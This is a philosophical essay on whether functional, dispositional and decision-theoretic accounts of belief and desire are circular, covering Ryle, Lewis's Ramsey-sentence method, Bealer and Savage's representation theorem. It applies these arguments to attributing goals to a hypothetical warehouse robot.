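# Circularity objections to functional and dispositional accounts of belief and desire, and what they mean for AI goals

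## What it means for an account of belief and desire to be circular

People most often explain why someone did something by mentioning beliefs and desires. Nora puts the kettle on because she wants tea and believes that boiling water is the way to get it. In philosophy, a belief is a state that represents how things are and guides action accordingly. It need not be conscious or carefully considered; most adults believe that they have heads but hardly ever think about it. A desire is a state that moves its holder to bring something about. Many philosophers of mind explain what makes a state a belief or a desire by what the state does: how it arises, what other states it combines with, and what behaviour it leads to. The circularity objection is that nobody can describe what a belief does without mentioning desires, or what a desire does without mentioning beliefs, so these accounts use the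 notions they are supposed to explain.

The objection also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because researchers talk in a similar way about the goals of their systems. A goal here is what people say an AI system pursues. It is the counterpart of a desire, but it doesn't require the system to be conscious or feel anything. Some philosophers already leave feeling out of their accounts of human desire, which makes it more reasonable to leave it out for AI. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes an account that defines desire by how it works with belief to produce action, not by any particular feeling.

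We can't tell beliefs from desires by what they are about, because one person can believe that it will snow while a second wants it to snow and a third is afraid that it will. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes, or attitudes towards a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. Since the proposition is the same for all three people, the difference must lie in the attitude. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many philosophers and cognitive scientists look for that difference in the causes and effects of the state.

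### Dispositions and functional roles

A disposition is a tendency to do something under given conditions, and a thing can have that tendency even if the conditions never arise. Salt in a dry cupboard is still soluble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dispositions separates the stimulus condition (contact with water) from the manifestation (dissolving), and notes that both are easier to state for solubility than for fragility, where it is unclear whether splintering counts as well as shattering.

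The simplest dispositional account of desire in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) is that to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. Janet craves a mango but isn't willing to go shopping for one. She counts as desiring it because she would get one if it were more convenient, which seems right. But a woman who stutters is disposed to act so as to stutter, and it would be odd to conclude that she wants to. The usual repair is to say that an organism desires something when it is disposed to do whatever it *believes* is likely to bring that thing about. This excludes stuttering, because the woman does not stutter as a means to anything. The repaired definition may still be too broad, since a nervous tennis player who believes that a certain way of serving will produce a double fault can find himself serving that way. The more important point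 here is that the definition of desire now uses the word "believes".

Dispositional accounts of belief face the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes a traditional account on which believing something means being disposed to act as though it were the case. But a person who believes that it will rain will take an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep the water off and does not want to get wet. Someone who likes getting wet can believe just as firmly that it will rain and leave the umbrella at home. So the account either misdescribes that person or needs a clause about what people want. With that clause, belief is explained through desire and desire through belief.

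A functional role is broader than a disposition. It is the whole pattern of causes and effects that links a state to inputs, other states and behaviour, whereas a dispositional account includes only the effects. For instance, looking at a red shirt in good light typically causes the belief that the shirt is red, and this cause is part of the belief's functional role. Functionalism is the view that a state is a belief or a pain because of its causal relations to stimulation, behaviour and other mental states, not because of the material that realises it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Functionalism*, 2004). Hard drives are a standard comparison. They can be plastic or steel and can use magnetic tape or lasers, but they are all hard drives because of how they interact with a computer.

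The richer description does not automatically remove the circle. One of the roles functionalists most often give belief is, roughly, that believing an action would lead to some result typically causes an intention to act when combined with a desire for that result and no stronger desire against it. This description of belief mentions desire twice. Functionalists have a formal method for defining all the states together, but whether it removes the circle or only moves it is a separate question.

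### Analysis and recognition

How serious a circularity is depends on what the account is for. Take the definition "a forged banknote is one that an experienced cashier would judge to be forged". It works quite well for catching forgeries, because a shopkeeper can show a note to the cashier and act on the verdict without already knowing whether the note is genuine. But it doesn't explain what forgery *consists in*, because the cashier's judgement is itself a judgement about forgery. A reader who didn't know what forgery was would learn nothing about it from this definition, not even that it has to do with who printed the note.

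Some circular descriptions don't help with recognition either. If the definition of a forged note were "one that a cashier *correctly* judges to be forged", the shopkeeper would need to know that the note was forged before she could tell whether the cashier was correct. A circular description is harmless when people can check its condition without already knowing the answer, and when they offer it only as a way of checking.

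"People tend to do what they believe will get them what they want" is harmless as a description. It is true, and it helps anyone who has a fair idea of what a neighbour believes to work out what the neighbour wants. An analysis has to meet a stricter standard, because it is meant to say what beliefs and desires consist in. The philosophers Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, insist that such an account may not presuppose either notion in any way. Their main target is Michael Smith's account, which is built on "direction of fit", the idea that a belief has to match the world, whereas a desire requires the world to change to match it. They report that another philosopher, Lloyd Humberstone, thought Smith was clearly not offering an analysis, in which case circularity would not be a failure. Sobel and Copp disagree. They read Smith as answering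 the question "What is a desire?", and on that reading circularity would be a failure.

Some philosophers explain a belief by dispositions but have given up on analyzing it in non-mental terms, so they freely mention other beliefs and desires when they spell out the dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief calls them liberal dispositionalists. Their position is respectable, but it gives little help to anyone who hoped to show that beliefs are wholly physical, since it relates belief to further mental states that may or may not be physical themselves. A researcher who wonders whether an AI system has goals seems to face a similar problem. Learning that the system has a goal if it does what it believes will achieve the goal doesn't help her much when it is just as unclear whether the system believes anything.

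### The robot at the junction

Suppose a warehouse robot always turns left at a junction where it could also turn right. At least three explanations fit this behavior.

| What the robot pursues | How it represents the junction | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the charger | Charger on the left | Turns left |
| Reaching the parcel | Parcel on the left | Turns left |
| Keeping away from the parcel | Parcel on the right | Turns left |

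"Represents" is used here for the robot as "believes" is used for people. It means that some state of the robot stands for the layout of the warehouse and steers the robot accordingly. The turn alone is not enough to tell which row is correct. It does not even show that the robot has a goal, since a jammed wheel, the robot's equivalent of the stutter, would produce the same turn.

According to the simple formula, the robot's goal is whatever it is disposed to bring about. But turning left brings about many things. The robot enters the left-hand aisle, gets closer to everything in it, uses some battery and perhaps blocks a forklift. The formula offers no way to pick one of these as the goal. It does worse when the robot's map is wrong. Suppose someone moved the charger to the right-hand aisle last night and the stored map was not updated. The robot turns left and runs out of power. An engineer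 would naturally say that it was heading for the charger with a bad map. But in those circumstances, the robot was disposed to bring about its own arrival at a place with no charger.

A defender of the formula can reply that one turn in one layout is too little evidence, and that the relevant disposition is what the robot would do across many layouts if its map were right. This reply is probably correct. But the condition that the map is right concerns how the robot represents the warehouse, and the formula is incomplete without some condition of that kind.

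Suppose an engineer says that a robot has the goal of reaching the charger if it is disposed to do whatever it represents as leading to the charger. She then has to explain what it is for the robot to represent the charger as on the left. If she says that the robot is disposed to turn left when it has the goal of reaching the charger, her account is circular, because she has used representation to explain the goal and the goal to explain representation.

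### Three complaints

People who object to the amended formula may have any of three complaints in mind, and it is easy to slide between them.

The complaint of **circular definition** is that a definition uses, openly or in disguise, the notion it is meant to explain. Disguised uses are harder to catch. Sobel and Copp point out that describing someone as perceiving *that* the road is wet already implies that she believes it is wet, so "perceives" can bring belief into a definition that never contains the word "belief". An engineer's "detects" or "registers" might do the same for the robot. A restatement would answer the complaint if its explanation used neither belief nor desire, nor anything that implies either. The engineer could say that the robot stores a position in a memory cell that the camera writes to and the steering program reads from, which mentions no goal. Someone may still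 ask why the contents of that cell count as representing the charger, and the restatement succeeds only if the answer does not depend on the robot's goal.

**Mutual dependence** is a fact about how beliefs and desires work. The effect of each on behaviour depends on the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on functionalism gives the example of Gene, who believes it is going to rain but takes no raincoat because he enjoys singing in the rain. The entry also describes experimenters who tried to explain animal behaviour without mentioning mental states. They kept their rats at a fraction of normal body weight, so the rats reliably wanted food. The learning results were neat partly because the experimenters had fixed this desire without saying so.

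This mutual dependence does not make a definition circular. Which doors a key opens depends on the locks, and which keys a lock accepts depends on the keys, yet a locksmith can measure the shape of each separately. An account of belief and desire that left out the dependence would be wrong about Gene. The complaint should be met with a description of how the two states jointly produce behaviour, or with an experiment that holds one fixed while the other varies, as the one with the hungry rats did. A further problem may arise if each state is defined in terms of many others. Creatures that differ in some of their states may then share none of them, and functionalists have had to say how close a match is close enough.

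**Underdetermination** means that several different assignments of beliefs and desires fit all the evidence one is allowed to use. The table above is a small example. The natural response is to collect more facts, which is sometimes enough. Suppose the parcel is really on the left, and someone carries it to the right in full view of the robot's camera. The robot should keep turning left if it was heading for the charger, but should now turn right if it was heading for the parcel and noticed the move.

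The third row is harder to rule out. Suppose the robot avoids the parcel and its map is inverted, so it shows the parcel on the right whenever it is on the left. When the parcel moves, the inverted map changes too, and this robot also starts turning right. As long as left and right are the only options, a robot that seeks the parcel with a true map and one that avoids it with an inverted map will behave alike wherever the parcel is. A third corridor might help tell them apart, because going straight on would be as good a way to avoid the parcel as turning.

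Another way to choose between the assignments is to add a principle that ranks them, for instance that representations formed in good viewing conditions are mostly true. This favours the robot with the true map, but it also introduces a claim about representation, and anyone who wants to define goals from behaviour alone will have to explain where that claim came from. We could also stop trying to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief reports that Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson both accept that incompatible interpretations can sometimes be equally good, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct.

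Circularity and underdetermination can each occur without the other. If the designer's records proved that the robot was built to find the charger and had a correct map, they would remove the underdetermination, but the engineer's pair of definitions would be just as circular as before. Conversely, someone could avoid circularity by describing the robot purely in terms of cameras, memory cells and motors, and still find that two assignments of goals and representations fit the description equally well.

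Sobel and Copp charge that the direction-of-fit account defines belief and desire circularly. They claim that it distinguishes beliefs from desires by how a state responds to a second state with contrary content. If this second state is or implies a belief, they argue, the account presupposes the distinction it was supposed to explain. If the second state is anything weaker, such as an appearance that the holder can dismiss, they argue that the account misclassifies some beliefs and desires. The question is whether this dilemma holds, and whether anything like it also applies to the definitions and measurements that researchers use for the goals of AI systems.

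## From behaviourism to functionalism: defining belief and desire together

The best-known dispositional account of the mind comes from Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). For Ryle, to believe that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin is to have a set of tendencies. Someone who believes it readily tells others that the ice is thin, objects when they deny it, draws conclusions from it and skates warily. The tendencies also include dwelling on imagined disasters, which no bystander could observe. According to The Philosophers' Magazine, Ryle embraced mental vocabulary and tried to show that it has a conceptual connection with what people do and say.

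Strict logical behaviourism makes the more ambitious claim that every statement about a mental state means the same as some statement about behavioural dispositions. "Amelia is thirsty" would mean roughly that Amelia is disposed to drink water if someone offers it to her. Schlosser, in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable* (2020), separates this claim about meaning from the claim that being in a mental state consists in having the dispositions and sometimes showing them. Behaviourists hoped to establish the second claim through the first, so they needed translations that kept the meaning of the original statements without using mental terms.

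### Why the provisos never run out

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the standard objection to two books from 1957, Roderick Chisholm's *Perceiving* and Peter Geach's *Mental Acts, Their Content and their Object*. Chisholm and Geach objected that no mental state leads to any particular behaviour unless the person has certain other mental states too.

*Is functionalism compatible with psychologism?* (Speaks 2004) gives the example of Tom, who believes that there are cookies in the drawer. A behaviourist might explain this belief as a disposition to open the drawer and eat what is inside. But Tom will not have that disposition if he also believes that the cookies are poisoned, or if he wants to lose weight and thinks that cookies would get in the way. The behaviourist can add that Tom must want cookies, must not believe they are poisoned, and must have no stronger desire that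 he believes eating them would frustrate. Each added condition removes a counterexample but uses "want", "believe" or "desire" to do so.

Bealer (1978), in *An Inconsistency in Functionalism*, explains why the behaviourist can't replace "Tom wants cookies" with something observable, such as the number of hours since his last meal. Going without food might produce a desire for food in someone who believes that eating relieves hunger, but not in someone who believes that eating will give him painful cramps. The behaviourist then has to say, in observable terms, how a person comes to believe that eating will give him cramps. Perhaps he read it in a medical textbook, but reading the page may produce the belief only if he wants to work through its calculations. So the inputs to a mental state, like its outputs, depend on other mental states.

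Desire has the same problem, because its dispositional definition needs the word "believes", as the stuttering example showed. Bealer quotes the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who concluded that the relevant dispositions cannot be specified in purely behavioural terms without circularity.

A behaviourist might turn to speech instead, and propose that Tom believes there are cookies in the drawer if he is disposed to say so when asked. But this requires Tom to want to tell the truth, and he may prefer to keep the cookies for himself. Schlosser considers the reply that Tom may still be disposed to answer honestly when a wish for secrecy would stop him, just as a glass is still fragile when its packaging would stop it from breaking. The behaviourist then needn't list the things that could interfere. Schlosser grants that this may deal with the counterexamples, but thinks the account is still incomplete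 because it leaves out how a desire for secrecy can stop someone from expressing a belief, which is part of what belief and desire are.

Chisholm's own argument starts from language and reaches the same result without mentioning desire. A. J. Ayer had suggested that a man believes there are unicorns if, among other things, he is disposed to utter sentences with words that refer to unicorns. This suggestion helps a behaviourist only if someone can explain "refer" in behavioural terms. Rudolf Carnap had tried something close to this, proposing in effect that a word applies to any object that meets the condition for the speaker to be willing to use the word for it.

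Chisholm imagines Karl, a German speaker who sees a fox and mistakes it for a dog. Karl says yes to the question "Hund?", so on Carnap's definition the fox meets the condition for being a "Hund". Suppose we revise the definition to count only the condition that objects meet *more often than not*. If this was the only fox Karl ever met, the revised definition implies that his word "Fuchs" does not apply to it. The obvious repair is to speak of the condition that Karl must *believe* the object meets. This gives the right answer, but then we can't use reference to explain belief. Carnap later conceded that an account of what words designate should rest on belief. Chisholm also warns that behaviourist-sounding phrases, such as "being ready for" something or "behaving appropriately to" it, bring in the same kind of notion as belief.

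### Lewis's method

Functionalists accept that belief and desire depend on each other and try to define them together. David Lewis worked out the general procedure in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), building on an idea of Frank Ramsey's, and applied it to the mind in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972).

Lewis introduces the procedure with a detective explaining a murder to a group of listeners. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. X had been Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners have never heard the names "X", "Y" and "Z" before, and the detective does not explain them, but they understand him because the story gives each name a role. If they learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of no other three people,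 they must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

The detective could have begun with "There are three people such that" and told the same story about them, losing almost nothing. That version is the Ramsey sentence of his theory.

Lewis calls the newly introduced words T-terms and all other words O-terms. An O-term need not describe anything observable. It only has to be a word that people already understood before the theory came along. In general, the procedure is as follows:

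1. Write the theory as one long sentence, T[t₁, ..., tₙ], where t₁ to tₙ are the T-terms.
2. Replace each T-term with a variable of its own. This gives T[x₁, ..., xₙ], which contains only O-terms and variables. Any list of things that makes it true is a *realisation* of the theory.
3. Put "there are x₁, ..., xₙ such that" in front. This is the Ramsey sentence, ∃x₁...∃xₙ T[x₁, ..., xₙ]. It has exactly the same consequences as the original theory among sentences that contain no T-terms.
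4. Define each T-term by its place in the list. The term t₁ names the first member of the one and only realisation, t₂ names the second, and so on. If there is no realisation, or more than one, the terms name nothing.

For psychology, Lewis takes the theory to be common sense, meaning the platitudes everyone knows about how mental states, sensory stimuli and bodily responses cause one another. A few of these may be wrong, so he requires only that most be true. The T-terms are the names of mental states.

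Lewis calls it a myth that anyone introduced the word "belief" in this way. His working hypothesis is that our mental words mean what they would have meant if the myth were true, and he admits that he has not tested it. The method shows how to define mental terms without a circle, but whether the definitions are right depends on this hypothesis about what ordinary words mean.

Lewis accepted some circular definitions. He thought we might correctly define red as the property that tends to cause sensations of red, and also correctly define a sensation of red as the state that red things tend to cause. Nobody could learn both terms from these definitions alone, but Lewis's response was "so what?" Sobel and Copp would be unlikely to accept such a pair, because they don't allow an analysis of desire to make hidden use of belief. But the four steps above don't require us to accept circular definitions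 of this kind.

### A Ramsey sentence for the robot

The warehouse robot from earlier makes a small example. Several explanations fit its left turn, and an engineer now backs one of them with a theory. Let B be the state of representing the charger as on the left, and D the state of having the goal of reaching the charger. L is a particular pattern of voltages from the camera. The theory is:

Reading L causes B, and a low battery causes D, and B and D together cause a left turn.

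B and D are the T-terms. Replacing them with variables gives a formula that we can call T[x, y]:

Reading L causes x, and a low battery causes y, and x and y together cause a left turn.

The Ramsey sentence is then:

∃x ∃y (reading L causes x, and a low battery causes y, and x and y together cause a left turn)

In other words, the robot has one state caused by reading L and another caused by a low battery, and together they make it turn left. The sentence mentions voltages, a battery, a turn and causation, but not representation or goals.

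The definitions follow from step 4:

B = the x such that ∃y ∀u ∀v (T[u, v] if and only if u = x and v = y)

D = the y such that ∃x ∀u ∀v (T[u, v] if and only if u = x and v = y)

The part after "such that" only ensures that exactly one pair of states fits the engineer's theory. B is the first state in that pair, and D is the second. The definition of B does involve another state, but it identifies that state by its connection with the battery and the left turn, not by calling it a goal, so someone who had never heard of goals could use the definition. In her earlier attempt, the engineer explained representation and the goal in terms of each other. The same steps can be applied to paired definitions of human belief and desire, such as Robert Stalnaker's.

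Suppose a technician now opens the robot. She finds that reading L switches memory cell 14 to 1, that a low battery raises a flag in the power controller, and that the steering program turns the robot left when both have happened. If no other pair of states fits the definition, B is the state of cell 14 being at 1. According to Lewis, this identity follows from the definition and the technician's findings, so nobody has to decide to equate the two.

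The theory's terms also either all name something or all name nothing. Suppose the engineer was wrong and nothing in the robot responds to a low battery. Then no pair of states fits her theory, and strictly speaking "B" names nothing, even though reading L still switches the cell to 1. Lewis relaxes this by letting the terms name whatever comes nearest to fitting the theory, provided it comes near enough and nothing else comes equally near.

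The method removes circularity only if the O-terms are free of belief and desire. If the sentence had used "detects" in place of "reading L", it would have kept a notion of representation, because the engineer would not have replaced "detects" with a variable. On the output side, Speaks draws on the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby to discuss a worry about the word "behaviour". If "behaviour" means intentional action, and intentional action is behaviour that beliefs and desires explain, then the definition is circular again.

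Functionalists can avoid this by describing outputs as mere bodily movements, as Lewis does with his "motor responses". But Hornsby objects that common sense has no platitudes about beliefs and arm trajectories. Common sense connects Tom's belief with opening the drawer and eating cookies, and whether he eats any also depends on whether the belief is true. This is a more serious difficulty for a theory built from common sense than for a scientific theory, since psychologists may discover links between beliefs and bodily movements that ordinary people have never noticed. The problem doesn't arise for the robot, because its left turn is simply a movement of the wheels.

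### What the action clause leaves out

The last clause of the engineer's theory is symmetric between the two states. If x and y together cause a left turn, so do y and x. Suppose we delete the clauses about the voltages and the battery. If the cell and the flag, in that order, fit what remains, they also fit it in the reverse order. The theory then has two realisations, so by the rule in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, "B" and "D" name nothing.

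A looser kind of definition, which Bealer finds in work by R. M. Martin and Paul Grice, doesn't require a unique realisation. Under it, the robot would be in B if there are states x and y that fit the theory and the robot is in x, and it would be in D if there are such states and the robot is in y. With only the action clause left, a robot whose flag is up would satisfy both definitions, even if its cell were at 0. Neither definition would be circular, but they would not separate representations from goals.

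So in this theory, only the clauses about causes distinguish B from D. They assign the cell to B and the flag to D, but they don't explain why the cell's state is a representation and the flag's state is a goal. Suppose a colleague of the engineer prefers to say that the flag represents the battery as low, and that the cell gives the robot the goal of entering the left-hand aisle. On her theory, reading L causes the goal, a low battery causes the representation, and the two together cause a left turn. When she replaces her terms with variables, she gets the same Ramsey sentence. The two engineers agree about everything in that sentence but disagree about which state is the goal.

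To settle the disagreement, the engineers need some independent difference between beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sketches an account on which beliefs are states that perception or inference produces in certain ways, while desires are states with certain causal relations to the system's goals and needs. The engineers couldn't use "goals", since that is what they are trying to explain. They might be able to keep "needs", but it doesn't help with this robot. A sensor raises the flag, which makes the flag look like a perceptual belief, but the flag also goes up when the robot needs to charge, which makes it look like a desire. Direction of fit is another proposed difference.

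Some of the symmetry comes from the crudeness of the example. Lewis treats belief as a single state that relates people to propositions, so his platitudes would also have variables for propositions. One platitude might be that someone who desires p, and believes that doing A would bring about p, tends to do A. Belief and desire are not interchangeable in this platitude, because the belief is about a means and the desire is about an end. But the engineers would then have to explain what makes the cell's state represent the proposition that turning left leads to the charger. If they explain this by what the robot is trying to reach, they are again using the goal to explain the representation.

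A richer theory might also break the tie by adding detail, for instance clauses about how beliefs give rise to further beliefs. But *How to Define Theoretical Terms* notes that a stronger theory runs less risk of having several realisations and more risk of having none. Detail is also needed to exclude things without minds. The Stanford entry on functionalism reports the worry that a theory made only of platitudes might be so undemanding that the economy of Bolivia would satisfy it. The engineer's three clauses are that undemanding, since a lamp with a light sensor and a thermostat wired in series could satisfy a theory of the same form.

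### States about one's own states

Bealer (1997), in *Self-Consciousness*, raises a different objection. He argues that Ramsey-style definitions give people's awareness of their own minds the wrong content. He targets the view that a mental property such as being in pain consists in having some more basic property, usually a physical one, that plays the right role. Philosophers often use the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, as a stand-in for whatever plays the role of pain in humans.

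Bealer starts from a principle that a full psychological theory should include in some form: if a person is in pain and introspects, he will be self-consciously aware that he is in pain. The first "in pain" describes the person's condition, and the second is part of what he is aware of. The standard method replaces both with the same variable, R₁, so that if a person has R₁ and introspects, he will be aware that he has R₁. The variable ranges over the basic properties that play the roles, and the firing of C-fibres plays the role of pain, so the definition requires the person to be aware that his C-fibres are firing. But people knew they were in pain long before anyone knew about nerve fibres. The same problem would arise for a person's awareness that he believes or wants something.

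Lewis's statement of the method assumes that T-terms occur in the theory only where one name for a thing can replace another without affecting the truth of the sentence. That replacement can fail in statements about what a person is aware of, believes or knows. In Chisholm's example, most people knew in 1944 that Eisenhower was in command, but did not know that the man who would succeed Truman was in command, although Eisenhower was that man. So Bealer's principle violates Lewis's condition. This does not answer Bealer, since a theory of the human mind presumably needs some such principle, but it suggests looking for a fault in the method before giving up on functionalism.

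McCullagh (2000), in *Functionalism and Self-Consciousness*, argues that the two occurrences of "in pain" do different jobs, so they should get different variables, and an extra clause can then state how the two are related. His example is "Simon is friendly and Simon is honest". A logician would normally use one symbol for Simon throughout, but could also use two, s and t, and add that s = t.

For pain, the extra clause can't be a simple identity, because that would bring Bealer's problem back. McCullagh proposes that when someone believes he has a mental property, he believes that he has some physical property that plays a certain role in him. The content of the belief is then about the role, not C-fibres. McCullagh adds that states could also play this role in a creature with a simpler psychology. Without some limit like this, the role in the content might itself involve self-conscious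 awareness, and the definition would need to be applied to its own result.

Michael Tooley also separates the two occurrences in his reply. He uses one quantifier over properties in the world for the states that cause things, and another over concepts for what a person is aware of. In support, he argues that if Bealer's reasoning were sound, it would also show that some terms that apply to things because of their basic physical properties have no Ramsey-style definition, which he finds very implausible. He traces the problem to theories that both treat a state as a cause and mention that state in describing what somebody thinks.

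I think both replies defeat the claim that the method cannot be extended to self-awareness, but each extension has a further requirement. McCullagh's works only if people think of their own pains by way of physical properties and roles, which is not how it seems to most people in pain. Tooley's needs an account of concepts that must not explain having a concept by what the thinker believes. As McCullagh notes, Bealer's objection doesn't apply to accounts of creatures that have no thoughts about their own mental states. It therefore doesn't affect the definitions of B and D for the junction robot.

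### Can behaviourists use the method too?

In 1978 Bealer questioned the general assumption that Ramsey sentences save functionalism, but not behaviourism, from circularity. He argued that, once we make the distinction between functional and ordinary explicit definitions precise, mental terms have functional definitions if and only if they also have ordinary explicit ones. If he is right, functionalists cannot say that functional definitions succeed while ordinary definitions in behavioural terms are impossible. But his argument depends heavily on how he distinguishes the two kinds of definition. His ordinary definitions include formulas that quantify over relations, so they allow much more than simple dispositional statements such as "Amelia is disposed to drink".

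Schlosser reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. Philosophers used to analyse dispositions as conditionals, so that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. Most have given this up because of cases like a fragile glass that wouldn't break when struck because a sorcerer would protect it at the last moment. Philosophers now commonly talk about a disposition's *causal basis*, the property that would bring about the effect in the right conditions, such as the molecular structure of a fragile glass. The causal bases of a person's dispositions can lie in different parts of the body, and they can interfere with one another. Someone who tends to fall asleep when tired may stay awake because he has drunk too much coffee.

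A behaviourist who accepts that behavioural dispositions have causal bases can let the variables in a Ramsey sentence range over those bases. She can then define pain, belief and desire together, exactly as the functionalist does. In the robot's case, she would say that cell 14 and the flag are the causal bases of its disposition to turn left.

Schlosser's version may not count as behaviourism, because it refers freely to internal states, which the behaviourist translations were meant to avoid. He replies that the real disagreement is over whether these states carry content about the world, which functionalists typically accept and behaviourists reject. Whichever label fits, his argument shows that we can remove the circle by referring to unnamed internal states and their causes and effects, without assuming that those states represent anything.

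Schlosser rejects behaviourism because he thinks it can't account for inner speech and mental imagery, or for the content of most desires. Someone may intend to move to another town before having any idea how, and no particular type of behaviour corresponds to that intention. Desires, too, are mostly for outcomes, and the actions they lead to depend on the person's beliefs. The engineer's theory of the robot has the same gap. It connects D with only one behaviour, a left turn, and one cause, a low battery, which doesn't settle whether D is the goal of reaching the charger or the goal of turning left.

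## Inferring beliefs and desires together from choices

Functionalists define belief and desire together by their causes and effects. Another way to allow for mutual dependence is to start from someone's choices and look for beliefs and desires that together make those choices reasonable. An interpreter who works this way doesn't need to know either the beliefs or the desires first. Frank Ramsey, whose idea also lies behind the Ramsey sentence, proposed an early version in "Truth and Probability" (1926).

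### Measuring belief and desire with bets

Ramsey wanted to measure how confident people are and how strongly they want things. We might try to find out how confident Nora is that it will rain by offering her a bet on it. If she refuses, she may think rain unlikely, or she may not care much about the prize. To interpret the refusal, we need to know how much she wants the prize, and we usually learn that by seeing what risks she will take to get it.

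According to Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Ramsey sketched a way to measure a person's degrees of belief, along with conditions that the person's preferences must meet for the measurement to work. The measurement starts with an "ethically neutral" proposition, meaning one whose truth or falsity does not matter to the person in itself. For most people, a coin landing heads is like this.

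Suppose Nora would rather spend the weekend by the sea than at home. We offer her two bets. One gives her the sea if the coin lands heads and home if it lands tails, and the other swaps the prizes. If she doesn't mind which bet she gets, her degree of belief in heads must be 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* give the reasoning. Let p be her degree of belief in heads, and let S and H be the utilities of sea and home, where a utility is a number for how strongly she desires an outcome. Her indifference means that

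pS + (1 − p)H = pH + (1 − p)S

which simplifies to (2p − 1)(S − H) = 0. Since she prefers the sea, S − H is not zero, so p must be 0.5. We didn't need to know how much she prefers it.

We can now use the coin to measure Nora's desires. Let home have a utility of 0 and the sea a utility of 100. These numbers are arbitrary, like the zero and the size of a degree on a thermometer. If she is indifferent between a museum trip and a coin toss for sea or home, the museum trip is worth 50. If she is indifferent between dinner out and a coin toss for sea or museum, dinner is worth 75. With these utilities we can measure her confidence in things other than coin tosses. If she is indifferent between dinner for certain and a bet that gives her the sea if a horse called Bramble wins and home if it loses, her degree of belief that Bramble will win is 0.75.

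All of this assumes that Nora maximises expected utility: she weights the utility of each possible outcome by her degree of belief that it will happen, and picks the option with the highest total. If she dislikes gambling itself, the numbers will be wrong. Ramsey became less inclined to treat such numbers as psychological measurements. In a 1929 note, published as *Probability and Partial Belief*, he reinterpreted degrees of belief as a consistency condition on the theory that we maximise expected utility.

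### What a representation theorem proves

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the standard full treatment in 1954. In his framework, as Gaifman and Liu (2015) summarise it in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world. Taking an umbrella, for example, assigns "dry but encumbered" to rain and "encumbered for nothing" to sunshine.

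Savage assumes that the person can rank all acts consistently. If two acts have the same consequences in some states, her ranking of them must depend only on the states where they differ. He also considers constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state, and requires that her preference between two of them not depend on which event has occurred. His theorem says that if her preferences satisfy these and a few further postulates, there is exactly one probability function π, and one utility function u apart from the choice of zero and unit, such that she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. With finitely many states, the expected utility of an act f is

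π(s₁)u(f(s₁)) + π(s₂)u(f(s₂)) + ... + π(sₙ)u(f(sₙ))

This is a representation theorem, because it shows that we can represent certain preferences by a pair of functions.

The result is remarkable because the postulates mention only preferences, yet they yield both degrees of belief and strengths of desire. But it doesn't prove that π and u are the person's actual beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* credit this point to Lyle Zynda and to Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg, and add that some other formula might match the person's psychology better. Suppose her real degrees of belief are the squares of Savage's probabilities, and she weights utilities by the square roots of her degrees of belief. She will make the same choices, but her degree of belief in each side of a fair coin will be 0.25, so the two will not add up to 1.

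The reply in the notes is that the expected utility formula still seems to be the best explanation of her choices. This is reasonable, because the alternative squares a number only to take its root again. But the reply relies on a judgement about which psychological explanations are good, and that judgement does not come from her choices.

### Two readings of the same choices

The choices leave a more serious gap even if we insist on the expected utility formula. Suppose Nora supports a football team that has a match tomorrow. She can choose either a ticket that pays for ten lunches if the team wins and nothing if it loses, or a voucher for four lunches whatever the result. She takes the ticket.

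On the even-odds reading, she thinks a win and a loss are equally likely and values a lunch at 1 after either. On the gloomy-fan reading, she gives her team one chance in four of winning, but she enjoys everything more when it wins. A lunch is worth 2 to her after a win and two-thirds after a loss.

| | Even-odds reading | Gloomy-fan reading |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a win | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Probability of a loss | 0.5 | 0.75 |
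| Utility of the ticket after a win, after a loss | 10, 0 | 20, 0 |
| Utility of the voucher after a win, after a loss | 4, 4 | 8, 2.67 |
| Expected utility of the ticket | 5 | 5 |
| Expected utility of the voucher | 4 | 4 |

More choices of this kind won't help. The gloomy-fan reading halves the probability of a win and doubles the utility of everything that happens after one, so the product stays the same, and the changes for a loss also cancel out. In general, we can replace the probabilities π with any others, π′, that give each state some chance, as long as we also replace the utility u(x) of a consequence x in state s with

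u′(s, x) = u(x) × π(s)/π′(s)

Every act keeps its old expected utility, so every preference between acts stays the same.

The assumption that the utility of a consequence does not vary with the state rules out the gloomy-fan reading. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that Savage's probabilities are unique only because he implicitly assumes this. His postulate about constant acts does not rule out the reading, because on both readings Nora prefers four lunches to none after a win and after a loss. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler allow utilities to depend on events. The probabilities are then no longer unique, and they appeal to economic theory to select one set.

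Some kinds of state-dependence show up in choices. If winning made Nora enjoy lunches more but left her desire for money unchanged, she might prefer a lunch to ten pounds after a win and the ten pounds after a loss. An observer could detect that change and know that something other than her beliefs was involved. But if a win raised the value of all the prizes by the same factor, her choices wouldn't reveal it. This could plausibly happen, since a disappointed fan might get less out of everything.

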